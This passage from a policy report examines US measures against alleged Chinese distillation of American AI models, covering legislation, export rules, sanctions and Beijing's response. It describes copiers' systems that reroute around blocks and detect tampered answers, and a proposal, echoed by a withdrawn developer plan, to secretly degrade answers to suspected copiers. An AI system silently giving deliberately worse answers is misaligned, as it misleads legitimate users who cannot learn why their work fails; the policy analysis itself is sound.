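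Another gap is that xAI, the developer of Grok, did not belong to the Forum, as CNAS noted in June. Membership also doesn't guarantee equally strong defences. Google helped found the Forum, but copiers reportedly turned to Gemini in the autumn.

### Antitrust and privacy law

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and these labs compete for the same customers. Just Security expects a narrow exchange of security data to be lawful under the "rule of reason", by which a court weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. But each arrangement needs its own analysis, and cautious company lawyers can delay or narrow the exchange.

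The lawyers have some reason for caution, because resellers undercut the labs' list prices and an agreement among three labs to cut one off could look like an agreement to remove a discounter. A lab that receives a warning and decides for itself what to do about the account probably faces less legal risk.

In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns, because such data is technical and doesn't reveal prices. Congress wrote protections for this sharing into law the following year. Those protections don't clearly cover distillation, because the copier misuses a commercial service instead of breaking into a network. CNAS has called for similar guidance on distillation, and the Law Reform Institute, whose employee wrote the Just Security article,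 has formally requested it.

The Stored Communications Act limits when a provider may disclose customers' messages and records, but makes an exception for protecting the provider's own rights or property. CNAS says it is unsettled whether this exception covers sharing across the industry. CNAS wants the government to confirm that companies may exchange account details and hashed prompts, but not the prompts themselves.

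### What Washington has done

Some American measures are meant to stop Chinese labs from collecting model outputs, while others limit the computing power the labs can use to train on outputs they already have.

| Measure | Latest known status | What it mainly affects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House memo NSTM-4 | Issued 23 April; no penalties | Extraction |
| State Department warnings | Reportedly ordered 24 April | Extraction |
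| NSA, CISA and FBI advisory | Published in September; advice only | Extraction |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Through House committee in April; supporters still urging passage in mid-November | Both |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Announced in October | Extraction |
| Remote Access Security Act | CNAS urging passage in June | Both |
| Entity List entries for more Chinese labs | Supporters still urging them in mid-November | Use of the results |
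| Sanctions under emergency powers | Proposed by outside experts | Both |
| Licences for chips in overseas data centres | In force since 19 November | Use of the results |

In the April memo, the US government promised to share intelligence with American companies, help them develop defences and "explore" ways to hold foreign copiers accountable. A day later, the State Department reportedly told diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. According to Anthropic, large-scale extraction from Claude continued into July, so the warnings had no obvious deterrent effect. In July, the White House named a company in its accusation about Kimi K3 but did not impose a penalty either.

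In a joint cybersecurity advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The advisory describes systems that automatically switch to another route when a lab blocks one, and others that test whether a lab has tampered with the answers. If that is accurate, some copiers had prepared for stronger defences well before the reported move to Astra.

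The advisory calls distillation the core of these companies' AI development rather than a supplement to it. That goes further than the public evidence. Just Security, which favours sanctions, says the public record doesn't yet show how central distillation is to any particular lab.

Some of the models that DeepSeek allegedly copied also came out too late to fit the agencies' dates. The agencies say DeepSeek used the models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. R1 had already come out in January 2025. DeepSeek may have used the two models afterwards, for later versions of V3. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with open weights and a permissive licence, which Moonshot could have distilled without a fraudulent account. These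 details don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason to make more of the evidence public before imposing penalties.

### Bills and blacklists

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43–0 a week later, according to the bill-tracking site The Lobby (2026). The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to identify companies that had extracted outputs from closed American models, along with the networks that supplied fraudulent accounts. The government would publish a list of attackers, and a committee of officials would vote on adding them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. The president could also freeze their assets.

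On 15 November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging passage of the bill. The current Congress ends in early January, and bills that have not become law by then lapse. Even if the president signed the bill on 31 December, the 180 days would run until 29 June 2027. Copiers can switch models within a day, so the bill could punish past campaigns but would do little to interrupt one in progress.

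A newer proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act, relies on voluntary standards. According to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026), the federal standards agency NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among open-model developers, then write guidance for defending against attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Pat Harrigan, a sponsor, fears that rivals could stay six to twelve months behind American labs for 5% to 10% of the cost, then overtake them if American investment falters. The guidance would help smaller developers most, since OpenAI and Anthropic already have specialised defences.

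Adding a lab to the Entity List may not stop an American company from serving it, because, as CNAS explains, the Commerce Department doesn't currently treat cloud computing or answers from an AI model as controlled items. For example, the department listed Zhipu in January 2025, yet Anthropic caught the company extracting Claude's reasoning in June 2026. A listing would do more to restrict a lab's access to advanced chips. In January, the Trump administration made it easier for commercial Chinese buyers to apply for some of these chips, and a listing with a presumption of denial would override that change for the lab.

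CNAS therefore wants Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate cloud access to chips and access to models. It also proposes an emergency order banning American companies from supplying AI services to named Chinese developers. Anthropic already refuses to sell to those developers, so the ban would add legal pressure on cloud companies and routing services to check their customers. Those companies would still need a way to identify the accounts DeepSeek was secretly using.

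### The November computing rule

The measure with the most immediate force restricts access to computing power, not extraction itself. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, says its new rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing chip restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to give Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also covers foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is in China.

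The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 manages about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

989 × 16 = 15,824

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

Newer chips score higher, so it takes fewer of them to reach the limit. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that work together as one.

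A facility below the limit could still fine-tune a model on copied outputs. If 758 H100s each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, they could train a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 6.4 billion tokens, the estimated size of DeepSeek's R1 fine-tuning set, in about four and a half days per pass. Pre-training on ten trillion tokens would take roughly 1,600 times as long on the same chips. The rule therefore hinders building a new base model, or running very large rounds of reinforcement learning, much more than it hinders fine-tuning an existing model on Astra's replies.

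Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the limit must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or risk future export restrictions. Moonshot's existing rentals did not have to end on 19 November, although cautious suppliers may have ended them early. BIS is taking comments until 19 January, so the limit could still change.

### The case for penalties

Supporters of sanctions argue that a lab that copies a model stands to gain a great deal and risks very little. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* proposes a three-stage response. The government would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. If the labs continued, it would bar American cloud companies from supplying them with computing power for training, and sanction proxy operators and the individuals who ran the campaigns. Finally, it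 would freeze the labs' assets and bar Americans from dealing with them. At each stage, the government would state what the labs had to do to have the penalties lifted.

CNAS proposes imposing full sanctions on the resellers first. That makes sense if the aim is to interrupt extraction, because resellers depend on payments, accounts and servers outside China. Enforcement would still be difficult. When Microsoft sued a group that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models in 2024, the named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. An operator can also reopen under a new company name.

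The argument from incentives is plausible, and the spring warnings clearly failed to end the copying. It is less certain that stronger penalties would work. Zhipu kept distilling despite being listed, but it was listed over military modernisation and was offered no relief for stopping.

Supporters also cite national security. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) calls distillation a loophole in American chip controls, because a Chinese lab can copy capabilities that it lacks the computing power to develop. Just Security cites dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. SCSP found documented state use or research involving DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, but only indirect ties for MiniMax and Moonshot. The military argument is therefore weaker for Moonshot, the lab whose alleged use of Astra is best supported. Sanctions also can't withdraw weights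 that a lab has already published, so other Chinese developers can keep learning from them.

### Objections at home

The legal basis for punishing distillation is unsettled. Just Security says it is a new question whether systematically collected outputs count as trade secrets. Charges over fraudulent accounts would have a stronger legal basis, but American prosecutors would struggle to bring defendants in China to court.

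In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) supports the House bill but objects that it relies heavily on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that companies can rewrite at will. She would require deliberate account fraud combined with a systematic effort to extract capabilities. She also wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence whenever it names an attacker, because the allegations would probably come from AI companies and a mistaken listing could ruin an innocent firm.

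Maldonado asks for explicit protection for open-source development, academic research and security testing. The draft bill's penalties are aimed at entities linked to countries of concern, so an American student who trained a small model on Claude's answers would probably not face them. The bill also covers only closed models, but she warns that political pressure can extend such laws beyond their original targets.

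The September advisory recommends subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive. Three months earlier, Anthropic had apologised for planning to weaken some of Fable's answers without telling users. If a filter wrongly flagged a legitimate customer, that customer could build software on a deliberately poor answer and never learn why it failed, whereas an open refusal would at least allow them to complain.

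Sanctions would also burden American businesses. Many have built products on Chinese open-weight models, and freezing a Chinese developer's assets could disrupt their licences, hosting or payments. Cloud companies would also have to screen more customers. CNA's August headline, *Chinese AI models at the centre of growing divide in Silicon Valley* (2026), suggests that the industry is divided over such restrictions.

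The charge of hypocrisy weakens the American labs' moral case, since they face copyright suits over their own training data and may have breached some websites' terms to collect it. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, responded to Anthropic's February accusation by calling the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security replies that the Chinese campaigns involved tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, and that copyright owners can sue American labs in American courts. This reply works well when the complaint is fraud but much less well when it is only a breach of terms, which is another reason to prefer Maldonado's narrower definition.

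### Beijing's position

China's commerce ministry rejects the accusations altogether. In a statement on 9 September, it also accused Washington of trying to keep a monopoly on computing power and data, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry defended the technique but didn't address the false identities and stolen payment cards that Anthropic described.

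On 17 November, the ministry also warned of countermeasures over the computing rule, which took effect two days later, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Retaliating against American AI labs would achieve little, because they sell almost nothing in China. Just Security considers restrictions on critical minerals a more serious threat, since the United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths. Beijing has used mineral controls before, so an American penalty meant to protect AI companies could hurt manufacturers in unrelated industries.

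In its September statement, the ministry also said China was willing to discuss the issue on equal terms, and noted that the two countries' leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI. An agreement to act against fraudulent accounts and stolen cards would not require Beijing to accept that distillation itself is wrong.
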